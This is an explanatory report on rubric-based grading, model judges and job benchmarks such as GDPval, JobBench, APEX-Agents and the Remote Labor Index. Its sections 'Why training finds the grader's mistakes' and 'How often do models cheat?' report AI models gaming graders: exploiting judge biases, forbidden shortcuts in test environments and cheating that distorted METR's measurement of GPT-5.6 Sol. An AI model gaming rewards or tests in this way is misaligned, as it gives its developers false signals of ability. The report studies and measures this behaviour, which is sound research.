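Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76, which implies chance agreement of about 56%. The judges' agreement was therefore roughly three quarters of the way from chance to perfect. They could still be wrong, because four models can share a mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong judges made nearly the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, although the weak judge erred about seven times as often. In 36% of the cases where credit was wrongly given, a criterion asked for several things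 and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it hadn't stated. The rest were loose matches, such as a related concept in place of the right one. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between experts who trained and worked separately.

### Who should write the rubric?

Grading becomes very cheap if a model can also write the rubric. Wang and colleagues argue against relying on model-written rubrics, citing a 27% gap between them and expert-written ones. That figure comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), and it doesn't mean that model-written rubrics leave out 27% of what matters.

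Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already marked the one they preferred, then tested whether model judges picked the same one. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 57.8% of the time with a rubric it had written itself and 84.9% of the time with a human-written rubric. That gap is 27.1 percentage points, and across seven judges it ranged from 22 to 28. DeepSeek-V3.2's own rubric did help, since it was right only 38.8% of the time without any rubric, but 57.8% is still not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

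The pairs come from chat, coding, science and similar sources, not from professional documents. Zhang and colleagues also kept mainly hard cases, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. The reasons for the gap are still relevant to office work. Several methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26 to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched no human one. In one example, a user asked what savings a sum would produce over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that had made up a rate. Generating more rubrics, or refining them repeatedly, hardly helped. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that showing a model similar human-written rubrics brings its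 own rubrics closer to the human ones.

Even with human-written rubrics, the judges picked the wrong answer about 15% of the time. Sometimes a judge noted that an answer had failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was clearer.

FinProBench takes its grading criteria from finished work. Wang and colleagues collected 1,723 documents that practitioners in China's financial industry had produced, covering 57 occupations with at least 20 documents each. They used a language model to look for standards in each document and kept those that appeared in at least 60% of an occupation's documents. This can uncover rules that no task description mentions. For example, analysts at securities firms always include a section on risk, even if no one asks for one. About 65% of the criteria carry over from one task to another in the same occupation, so Wang and colleagues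 estimate that writing a rubric takes about 35 minutes instead of four hours.

To test the method, the researchers extracted standards from documents they had set aside and counted how many of these each rubric covered. In 30 occupations with familiar kinds of documents, such as research reports, rubrics from real work covered 90.7% of the standards, and rubrics that a model wrote from the task description alone covered 89.2%. In 27 occupations with specialised documents, such as statutory filings, rubrics from real work covered 99.1% and the model's rubrics covered 78.0%. Real documents therefore seem worth paying for mainly where the public internet contains few examples.

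The test favours the method somewhat, because it measures agreement with other documents of the same type. A habit that 60% of analysts share may be a mark of quality or just boilerplate. No practitioners checked the criteria. When the judges scored real professional documents on 20 tasks, the average was 73.7 out of 100, against about 70 for three AI agents. That difference is too small to be reliable with so few tasks. The professional documents lost about a quarter of the points on a rubric derived from the same profession's work, so either the rubric requires more than clients get or the judges miss things that are in the documents.

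### Why training finds the grader's mistakes

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a judge's score for a piece of work *y* into three parts:

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the quality the developer cares about, *B* is the judge's bias (such as a tendency to score long answers higher), and *ε* is random noise. The noise averages out over many rollouts, but the bias shifts scores in the same direction every time.

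GRPO cancels bias that is the same for every rollout. If the judge gives every note 0.1 too much, the group's mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. Bias that differs between rollouts does harm. Suppose eight notes are equally good and deserve 0.5, but the judge gives the two longest 0.6. The mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so the long notes get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. These are the same advantages as in the earlier example, where two of eight ledgers were correct. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, a small error by the judge can affect the weights as strongly as real success when the rollouts would otherwise score the same.

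A flaw in the judge affects training only if the model comes across it, because training can reinforce a pattern only when the model produces it and the judge rewards it (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026). Large training runs give the model many chances to do so.

Mahmoud and colleagues watched this happen. They trained a small open model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, while the panel of three stronger models re-marked the answers. At regular intervals they took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and counted the share that all three panel members rejected:

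| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training score rose steeply, but performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, HealthBench performance was still improving at the end of training.

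Using a strong judge didn't fix a flaw in the rubrics. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The rubrics mostly listed things to include, so the model learned to write more complete answers, but those answers also became less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### How often do models cheat?

An agent with tools can exploit weaknesses in its environment as well as a judge's taste. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step data and programming tasks that they could solve honestly but that also contained shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with OpenAI's o3 at 11.8%.

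DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 started from the same base model. DeepSeek trained the first by reinforcement learning alone and the second mainly by imitation of examples, and V3 exploited the tasks in only 0.6% of runs. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages cheating, although the training differed in other ways too. On harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available, Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.8% and o3's from 11.8 to 19.6%. Sonnet's increase is too small to be reliable by itself, but the rate rose for all 13 models. Models seem to cheat more when the honest solution is harder, and developers deliberately pick training tasks near the limit of what the model can do.

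*SpecBench* (2026) reports much higher figures. Agents raised the visible score without any real improvement in 73.8% of evaluations on one set of programming tasks and 46.8% on another. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 84% of baseline evaluations on the first set, though it exploited nothing in Thaman's standard tasks. Thaman looked for specific forbidden shortcuts, whereas *SpecBench* counts every gain on the visible measure that fails to show up in the real one, including ordinary overfitting, in which a program suits the cases its author can see. A model's rate of reward hacking therefore means very little without the tasks and the definition used to measure it.

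Better-built environments can greatly reduce cheating. Thaman separated the grader from the model's workspace, limited which files the model could reach, checked intermediate steps and rejected malformed output. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). These changes take engineering time. For programming, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also recommends formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code meets its specification, but there is no equivalent for work such as a note to the head of finance. For work graded with rubrics, the obvious remedy is a stronger judge, though it costs more to run. Developers can also stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's normal answers with those it gives when it can see the rubric. The gap between the two stopped closing at about the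 time real quality stopped improving, so developers can use it as a warning without a panel of expensive judges.

Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits. According to Barber and Denain, models got better at not cheating over the year to January 2026. Some models released afterwards did not show that improvement.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The time horizon came out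 as follows:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR estimates the horizon from how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, so the few longest tasks strongly affect the estimate. If a model cheats on several of them and METR counts these runs as successes, the success rate hardly falls across the suite, and METR has to extrapolate far past the longest task to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If METR leaves these runs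 out, it loses results on the tasks it needs to locate that length.

Counting cheating as failure seems the most defensible rule, because a client who asked for working software doesn't have it. But this rule probably understates ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication; METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

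### Which occupations can become training tasks?

Grading is one of several things that determine whether RL can teach a job. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) tried to estimate which jobs RL can teach across the whole US economy. They took 17,951 task descriptions for 894 occupations from O*NET, a US database of what workers do, and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash judge how feasible it would be to build an RL environment for each task.

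The model first decided whether the task requires a body. If so, the task scored zero, as 40.7% of them did. It then rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

| Dimension | A high score means that | Average for digital tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | a program can check the result | 4.5 |
| Simulability | developers can cheaply copy the setting | 5.4 |
| Observability | the relevant information is in digital form | 5.5 |
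| Variability | one case is much like the next | 3.7 |
| Decision depth | few decisions depend on earlier ones | 4.4 |
| Feedback | signals about performance are frequent and specific | 4.6 |
| Tool access | software can do the work without clicking through menus | 6.1 |
| Output | the work leaves something to inspect | 6.4 |

With $\bar S$ as the average of the eight ratings, a task's score is

$$RL = \frac{\bar S - 1}{9} \times 100$$

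An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance. Data entry keyers rank first with 71, payroll clerks score 66, and bookkeeping clerks, who would do the invoice task, rank tenth with 62. Dishwashers and stonemasons score zero. Scores are highest in the upper-middle part of the wage distribution and lower at both ends.

The best-known earlier index, by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), estimates whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Its correlation with the new index is 0.88 across occupations, mostly because manual work scores low on both. Among tasks that don't need a body, the correlation drops to 0.15. Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists rank high on the earlier index and low on the new one, because a language model can help with their writing but their main decisions are hard to simulate or score. Railroad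 conductors and gas plant operators show the opposite pattern because they write little but monitor systems with measurable outcomes and a limited set of actions.

The equal weighting is hard to defend. Suppose a task gets 10 on seven dimensions and 1 on verification, meaning that even rare experts disagree about whether someone did it well. Its average is 8.875 and its score is 87.5, well above that of any occupation in the index. Yet RL could not teach it reliably, because no grader could tell good attempts from bad ones. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink argue that a task that can be checked but not simulated is as unlearnable as one that can be simulated but not checked. That supports giving the two dimensions the same weight, but it also supports letting a very low rating on either one make the whole score low, which an average does not do. Such extreme cases are probably rare, since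 the ratings mostly rise and fall together. But it is unclear why they do. The eight dimensions could share a cause, or Gemini's eight ratings of each task could all reflect one general impression.

The ratings are also forecasts, because the instructions to Gemini allow for methods that developers could plausibly achieve within five years, including better model judges. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say the ratings still need to be checked against human experts and actual automation. They also stress that a high score doesn't mean a job will disappear, because wages, investment costs and law affect whether anyone automates it.

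### Does checkability decide what gets automated first?

RL requires a score that tracks success, and laboratories buy environments where such a score is easy to produce. On this view, models should improve first at work that is easy to check, even if people find it hard. The history so far is consistent with this, since models learned olympiad mathematics before they learned to file expense reports, which most people find much easier.

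Evidence from the labour market is thin. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink find that after the release of ChatGPT, job openings fell by about 2.9% for each standard deviation of their index, relative to less exposed occupations. The result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap began to open only in late 2024, which is consistent with an effect of RL, since OpenAI announced o1 that autumn. But the index correlates at 0.88 with general exposure to language models, so the effect of RL is hard to separate from that of language models in general.

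Rubrics and model judges weaken the argument because they expand what developers can check. No program can decide whether an answer to a medical question is good, yet a model trained against rubrics with a strong judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of its training run. Under the instructions for the occupational index, subjective work also counts as learnable when someone can break it down into criteria, so the index can't be used as independent evidence for the claim. FinProBench suggests where the criteria might come from in specialised professions, and companies such as micro1 are already buying the internal records that would supply them.

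How easily work can be checked still seems likely to influence the order, but more by making some work harder to grade than by ruling it out. Checking a ledger takes little effort, and the result is nearly impossible to dispute. Grading a statutory filing with a rubric takes real filings, a strong judge and continual fixes to the rubric, and the model will still learn some of the judge's mistakes. Decisions are hardest to grade when their quality becomes clear only much later. A rubric can grade a memo on whether to drop a supplier by checking whether it considers prices, late deliveries and alternatives. It can't measure whether the firm was better off a year later, so a model trained on it would learn to write persuasive memos but might not learn when to drop a supplier.

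## How do job benchmarks choose their tasks and compare AI with professionals?

The designers of a job benchmark have to decide which jobs to include, who writes the tasks, and which professionals to compare the model with. OpenAI documented these decisions in unusual detail for GDPval, its benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) described the method soon after the benchmark launched in September 2025, and a revised version appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

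### Nine sectors and 44 occupations

For GDPval, named after gross domestic product, OpenAI selected the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Together, they account for about 76% of GDP.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Chosen occupation with the highest total pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | Property and community managers, $25 billion |
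| Government | 11.3% | Compliance officers, $34 billion |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | Production supervisors, $51 billion |
| Professional and technical services | 8.1% | Software developers, $239 billion |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | Registered nurses, $323 billion |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | Financial managers, $148 billion |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | General and operations managers, $477 billion |
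| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | Non-technical sales representatives, $103 billion |
| Information | 5.4% | Producers and directors, $17 billion |

Within each sector, OpenAI ranked occupations by the total pay of everyone who works in them and took the top five that were mostly digital. GPT-4o sorted each occupation's O*NET tasks into digital and non-digital. An occupation counted as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The list has only four retail occupations, which is why it totals 44. Each occupation belongs to the sector that employs the most people in it, so private detectives count as retail.

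The 76% figure applies to whole sectors, and GDPval covers much less work than that. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, equal to roughly a tenth of US GDP, and the benchmark tests only the parts of their jobs done at a computer. Registered nursing qualified under the 60% test, but a nursing task asks for something like a care plan, so a high score doesn't measure bedside care.

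GDPval also gives every occupation the same weight. Concierges, who earn $1.8 billion in total, count as much as general and operations managers, whose total earnings are about 265 times as high. A model could therefore gain several points without improving at the work employers spend the most on.

### Writing the tasks

OpenAI required its experts to have at least four years of experience, and they averaged 14 years. Applicants went through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and about one in ten was accepted. Pay started at $40 an hour.

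Each expert wrote a request drawn from their own work, usually with files attached, and produced the document or other deliverable that a client or manager would expect. An AI model screened the submission for problems, such as a task that looked like five minutes' work. At least three people then reviewed it, and tasks averaged five reviews. One reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that a colleague could complete the task using only the material provided. This requirement makes the comparison with a model fair, but it excludes tasks that require getting missing information from someone else.

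OpenAI published the briefs and reference files for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and kept the other 1,100 private. All of the paper's scores come from the public tasks. The median public task takes an expert five hours and is worth $175 at median wages. The average is less clear because the paper uses 404 minutes in its cost calculation and 9.5 hours in its summary statistics. The 220 tasks involve 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O*NET but only 208 of its 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%.

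### One task, from brief to judgment

In one public *GDPval* task, the worker is a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026, ICLR poster). The club lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a house. The worker must produce a PDF that explains to the concierge team how to book these stays. It should be easy to follow, include screenshots and professional branding, and work both in print and on a screen. The worker receives two Word files, one listing the steps and the other containing the screenshots.

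An experienced concierge made one PDF and GPT-5 made another. A grader from the same occupation receives the brief, the two Word files and both PDFs, but isn't told who made which. The grader decides which PDF better fulfils the request, or calls a tie, and writes down why. Since the Word files already contain the steps, the PDFs can differ mainly in completeness, whether each screenshot is beside the right step, and appearance. A concierge at a real club might also ask colleagues where bookings tend to go wrong, but the task doesn't allow that.

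OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* quotes a grader's comment on an especially good output from that later model. The grader thought it looked like the work of "a professional company with staff", but still found minor errors to correct.

### What does a win-or-tie rate of 50% mean?

Each model attempts each task three times, and three graders compare each attempt with the expert's version. That gives nine comparisons per task and 1,980 across the public set. The headline figure is the win-or-tie rate:

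$$\text{win-or-tie rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

If GPT-5's golf-club PDFs won three comparisons, tied one and lost five, the rate for that task would be 4/9, or 44%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score at launch, 47.6%. The first version of the paper described this as "just over half", which the ICLR version corrects. GPT-4o, then about 15 months old, scored 13.7%, and GPT-5 scored nearly three times that, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

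Ties count fully in the model's favour, so a model equal to a professional would score above 50% when some comparisons are ties. If two equally good professionals tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win 45% and score 55%. At the same tie rate, a model scoring 50% would win 40% of comparisons and lose 50%. Ties seem to have been rare at launch, since GPT-4o scored 12.5% on wins alone. They may become more common as models and experts get closer in quality.

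AI work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. OpenAI asked additional experts to review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. They preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of ratings, called it acceptable but weaker than the human's in roughly half, and called it bad or catastrophic in the remaining 29%.

The average win rate also doesn't show how a model's wins are distributed across tasks. A model that scores 50% might always win on half the tasks and always lose on the rest, in which case an employer could safely give it the half it wins. If it instead had an even chance on every task, someone would have to check all its work. The launch results fall between these two cases. The strongest models came close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did poorly in some other sectors. Win rates also fell as tasks got longer.

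Small differences in score mean little with 220 tasks. Near 50%, the 95% margin of error is somewhere between about ±2 percentage points, if the nine comparisons on each task are independent, and about ±7, if they always have the same result.

### How reliable are the graders?

Patwardhan and colleagues score each comparison as 1 if the model wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. For two graders' scores *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub>, agreement is the average of

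$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

When two experts compared the same pair of documents, a win and a loss counted as no agreement, and a win and a tie counted as half. The experts agreed 70.8% of the time. They would have agreed 50% of the time if they had chosen at random with no ties, so they were about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If one document in each pair really were better and the experts made independent errors, 70.8% agreement would mean that each expert picked the better one about 82% of the time.

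Graders agreed most often on weak models, partly because those models' work is easy to tell apart from an expert's. Graders who chose the human version 87.5% of the time without looking at the work would agree with one another 78% of the time. For the strongest models, agreement must be below the 71% average, so grading is noisiest for the models that come closest to matching professionals. Averaging over many comparisons removes much of this noise but, as with model judges, it does not remove a preference that most graders share.

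Graders may have such a preference for good-looking layouts. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text deliverables, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text tasks come from different occupations than the PDF and PowerPoint tasks, so the content may explain some of the gap.

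They also tested this suspicion by telling GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting, and the result supported it. The instruction got rid of the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, although the model had learned nothing new about any occupation. The gain is real, because clients want reports without such defects, but a change in score can reflect better presentation as easily as better professional judgment.

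Comparing two deliverables takes an expert over an hour, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, guided by rubrics that experts wrote. It agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, about 5 percentage points less often than human graders agreed with each other. Agreement was lower on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. The grader also cannot reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access. OpenAI offers it to other researchers but still recommends human graders.

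### Cheaper and faster, before anyone checks the work

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the launch announcement, claims that models complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It adds that these figures cover only the models' running time and fees. The paper includes a more realistic case, in which an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

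$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the expert's time without AI. The expert needs 404 minutes and the review takes 109. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes and wins 39% of the time, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI:

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, model alone | Speed-up with review and repair | Cost saving factor with review and repair |
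| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.18× |

A model as fast as GPT-5 saves experts time only if it wins more than about 28% of comparisons, and GPT-4o slowed them down. Even a model that always won would make experts only 3.6 times as fast, because they would still spend 109 minutes reviewing its work. Once models win most comparisons, shortening the review would save more time than improving the documents.

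The formula probably understates the savings in one respect, because it treats every loss as a reason to start again, although many of the losing documents were usable. However, it assumes that the reviewer can recognise an inferior document without the expert's version for comparison. It also leaves out the review that human work normally gets, and it values experts' time at median wages, which probably underestimates what such experienced people cost.

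The most serious omission, which the paper acknowledges, is the cost of rare but severe mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses, recommending fraud and insulting a customer. Since GPT-5 failed to win 61% of the time, about 1.8% of all its deliverables were catastrophic.

The review-and-repair method saves about $55 on an average task that costs $361. If the reviewer missed every catastrophic mistake, the saving would disappear once the average one cost more than about $3,000. If the reviewer caught nine out of ten, the threshold would be about $30,000. A badly formatted PDF would not cost that much, but a wrong diagnosis might. The case for using a model therefore depends heavily on the occupation, even when the win rates are the same.

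### Work without colleagues or clients

A common objection to GDPval is that its tasks give the model too much information. SemiAnalysis argues that gathering context is a large part of real work, while each GDPval task supplies every detail the model needs, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. SemiAnalysis has a rival benchmark of longer agent work, GDPx, on which the best model scored 12% in November 2026. SemiAnalysis therefore has some stake in the argument, as do its partners, 14 companies that sell training data to AI developers and wrote the GDPx tasks, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026).

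Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their briefs give more context than real instructions often do, and they tested the effect of removing it. They cut the briefs to 42% of their original length on average, taking out hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter briefs, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. They also report that graders considered 89% of the public briefs about as clear as real instructions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the review process had already removed tasks that a colleague couldn't complete from the brief and files.

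GDPval also excludes work that requires talking to other people, extensive tacit knowledge, personal data or a company's own software, and it doesn't let the model revise a draft after feedback. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* suggests that models did less well in occupations that depend on relationships and on inferring what people leave unsaid. The results can't really establish that link, since no GDPval task involves interacting with anyone. For example, a model may lose on a social worker's report because it misjudged the family or because it left out a section.

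OpenAI fairly describes GDPval as a test of "well-specified knowledge work", so a GDPval score is not the share of a job that AI can do. Reconciling invoices would suit GDPval once someone had collected them and explained the firm's rules, but phoning the supplier about a missing invoice would not.

### Scores since the launch

Scores rose quickly after the launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to an independent review, *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025). In the ICLR poster, the top model beat or equaled industry experts in roughly 74% of comparisons, on briefs that contained the context it needed.

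OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal successor that uses longer projects in consulting, finance and design. In November 2026, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This gain can't be added to the 74% because it is measured against an earlier model and on different tasks.

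In all these tests, OpenAI chose the tasks, hired the graders and compared its own models with those of its competitors. A competitor's model won at launch, which is some evidence against favouritism, and the graders weren't told which model had produced each piece of work. However, they could sometimes have recognised a model from its output, because OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. OpenAI also ran the competing models through their makers' own apps, which it says gave them their best features, but ran its own models with a separate set of tools.

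A developer can also train a model for the developer's own test. OpenAI reports that further training of an experimental GPT-5 improved its GDPval performance, and presents this as a promising route to better models. The improvement could equally mean that the model learned what GDPval's graders like. Only tests on other work could distinguish between the two explanations.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs the main outside check, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. Every model uses the same harness, with a command line and web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. AI judges compare the deliverables in pairs, and the company converts the results into chess-style Elo ratings. In the second version, from June 2026, a rotating panel of three models replaced the single judge, and a rating of about 1,000 corresponds to the human experts' work, according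 to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual Elo formula, the probability that the higher-rated model wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where *d* is the difference in rating. A difference of 45 points gives about 56%, so the older model has a modest advantage. GPT-6 Astra used only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so it may have put in less effort rather than lacked the skill.

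Artificial Analysis runs the test independently of OpenAI, but with AI models instead of professionals as judges. Using a panel of judges should reduce the effect of any one model's bias toward its own style, but not the effect of mistakes the judges share. A rating above 1,000 means that the AI judges preferred the model's work to an expert's, which is weaker evidence than a win-or-tie rate from people in the occupation.

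### Choosing the work that people want to give away

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, object to choosing tasks by economic value because they say this treats AI as a replacement for workers. They start instead from WORKBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over each duty in their occupation. JobBench covers 35 occupations with an average rating above 3, and its 130 tasks come from duties that also scored above 3. Pay still matters, because they ranked the eligible occupations by total wages.

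The tasks for reporters illustrate the difference. In one GDPval task, the model receives a packet of sources and has to produce an edited article. Reporters most wanted to hand over checking facts against reference material, so a JobBench task gives the model several years of water-quality data, official guidance and health surveillance records. It has to find where pollution exceeded the legal limits, identify the communities at high risk and put together a package for publication. However, Li and colleagues compare only one of GDPval's 30 tasks per occupation, so the contrast may be less sharp across the full sets.

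Workers' wishes are a reasonable guide to which AI tools they would welcome, but they don't determine whether a tool replaces anyone. For example, a reporter may be glad to have a tool that checks tables, even if the newsroom's fact-checker loses a job to it. Workers could also change their minds as they see what the tools do well. OpenAI used a similar approach for unpaid errands, asking around 4,000 people what they wanted help with, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*.

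JobBench grades each task on an average of 36 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into chains, and a chain earns its points only if the work meets every criterion in it. For example, if a reporter's package names the right high-risk town but gives the wrong pollution limit, it gets no points for a chain that contains both. Grok 4.1 Fast, an inexpensive AI model, judges the work, and its scores stayed within 0.7% of those from a much more expensive judge.

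The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, earned 45.9% of the points on the harder half of the tasks. The choice of harness noticeably affected scores. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% in OpenAI's own harness and 33.1% in another. Li and colleagues had discarded any task on which a group of AI agents, over repeated attempts, failed to satisfy more than 90% of the rubrics between them. This removes many broken tasks but also work that no current agent can do, so the benchmark probably makes models look somewhat better than an unfiltered sample of the same duties would.

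The 45.9% measures something different from the 47.6% that Claude Opus 4.1 scored on GDPval. JobBench reports the share of a rubric's points that a model earned, and doesn't compare the model's work with a professional's. An experienced reporter might score 95% on the water-quality task, or might score less than the model if given the same 60-minute limit.

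## Why do benchmarks disagree about how much paid work AI can do?

In the winter of 2025–26, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71% of comparisons on GDPval. It completed 23% of the tasks on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, and 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI). The model's reasoning settings varied between tests, but the gap is so wide that most of it must come from differences between the benchmarks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compares the three. The benchmarks differ in the type of work, the information they supply, the grading and the software around the model.

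### Four benchmarks with low scores at launch

Mercor built the APEX-Agents benchmark from 33 simulated workplaces (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). Teams of professionals took roles such as partner and analyst and spent five to ten days on a client project, with one member of each team playing the client. The 480 tasks use the emails, spreadsheets and slides they produced, an average of 166 files per workplace. In one task, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a share price in one file and earnings in another. Experts estimated that the tasks take 1.8 hours on average. Each task has about four yes-or-no criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

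When Mercor launched the benchmark in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, at 24.0%. The task writers had tried draft tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and then made the tasks harder, so the low scores partly reflect how Mercor chose the tasks.

Scores have since risen a lot, but it is hard to say by how much. Mercor reported 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but its later *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* put Claude Opus 5 first with 43.5%, so the test or the scoring had presumably changed. Mercor's newest figures are 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 73.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. Mercor has ranked models both by the share of tasks passed and by the average share of criteria met, which is always at least as high, so 82.4% can't be compared directly with the 24.0% at launch. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark separately and reports a best pass rate of 59.1%, for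 Qwen4 Max.

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) consists mostly of work that clients had already paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought old projects from freelancers, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The 240 projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. Three reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good and would be accepted by a reasonable client.

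Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built the RLI. When it launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A year later, Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, or 51 and 50 of the 240 projects.

Mazeika and colleagues report that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it sounds. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree almost as often (0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2%), because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers' audit of every success is more reassuring.

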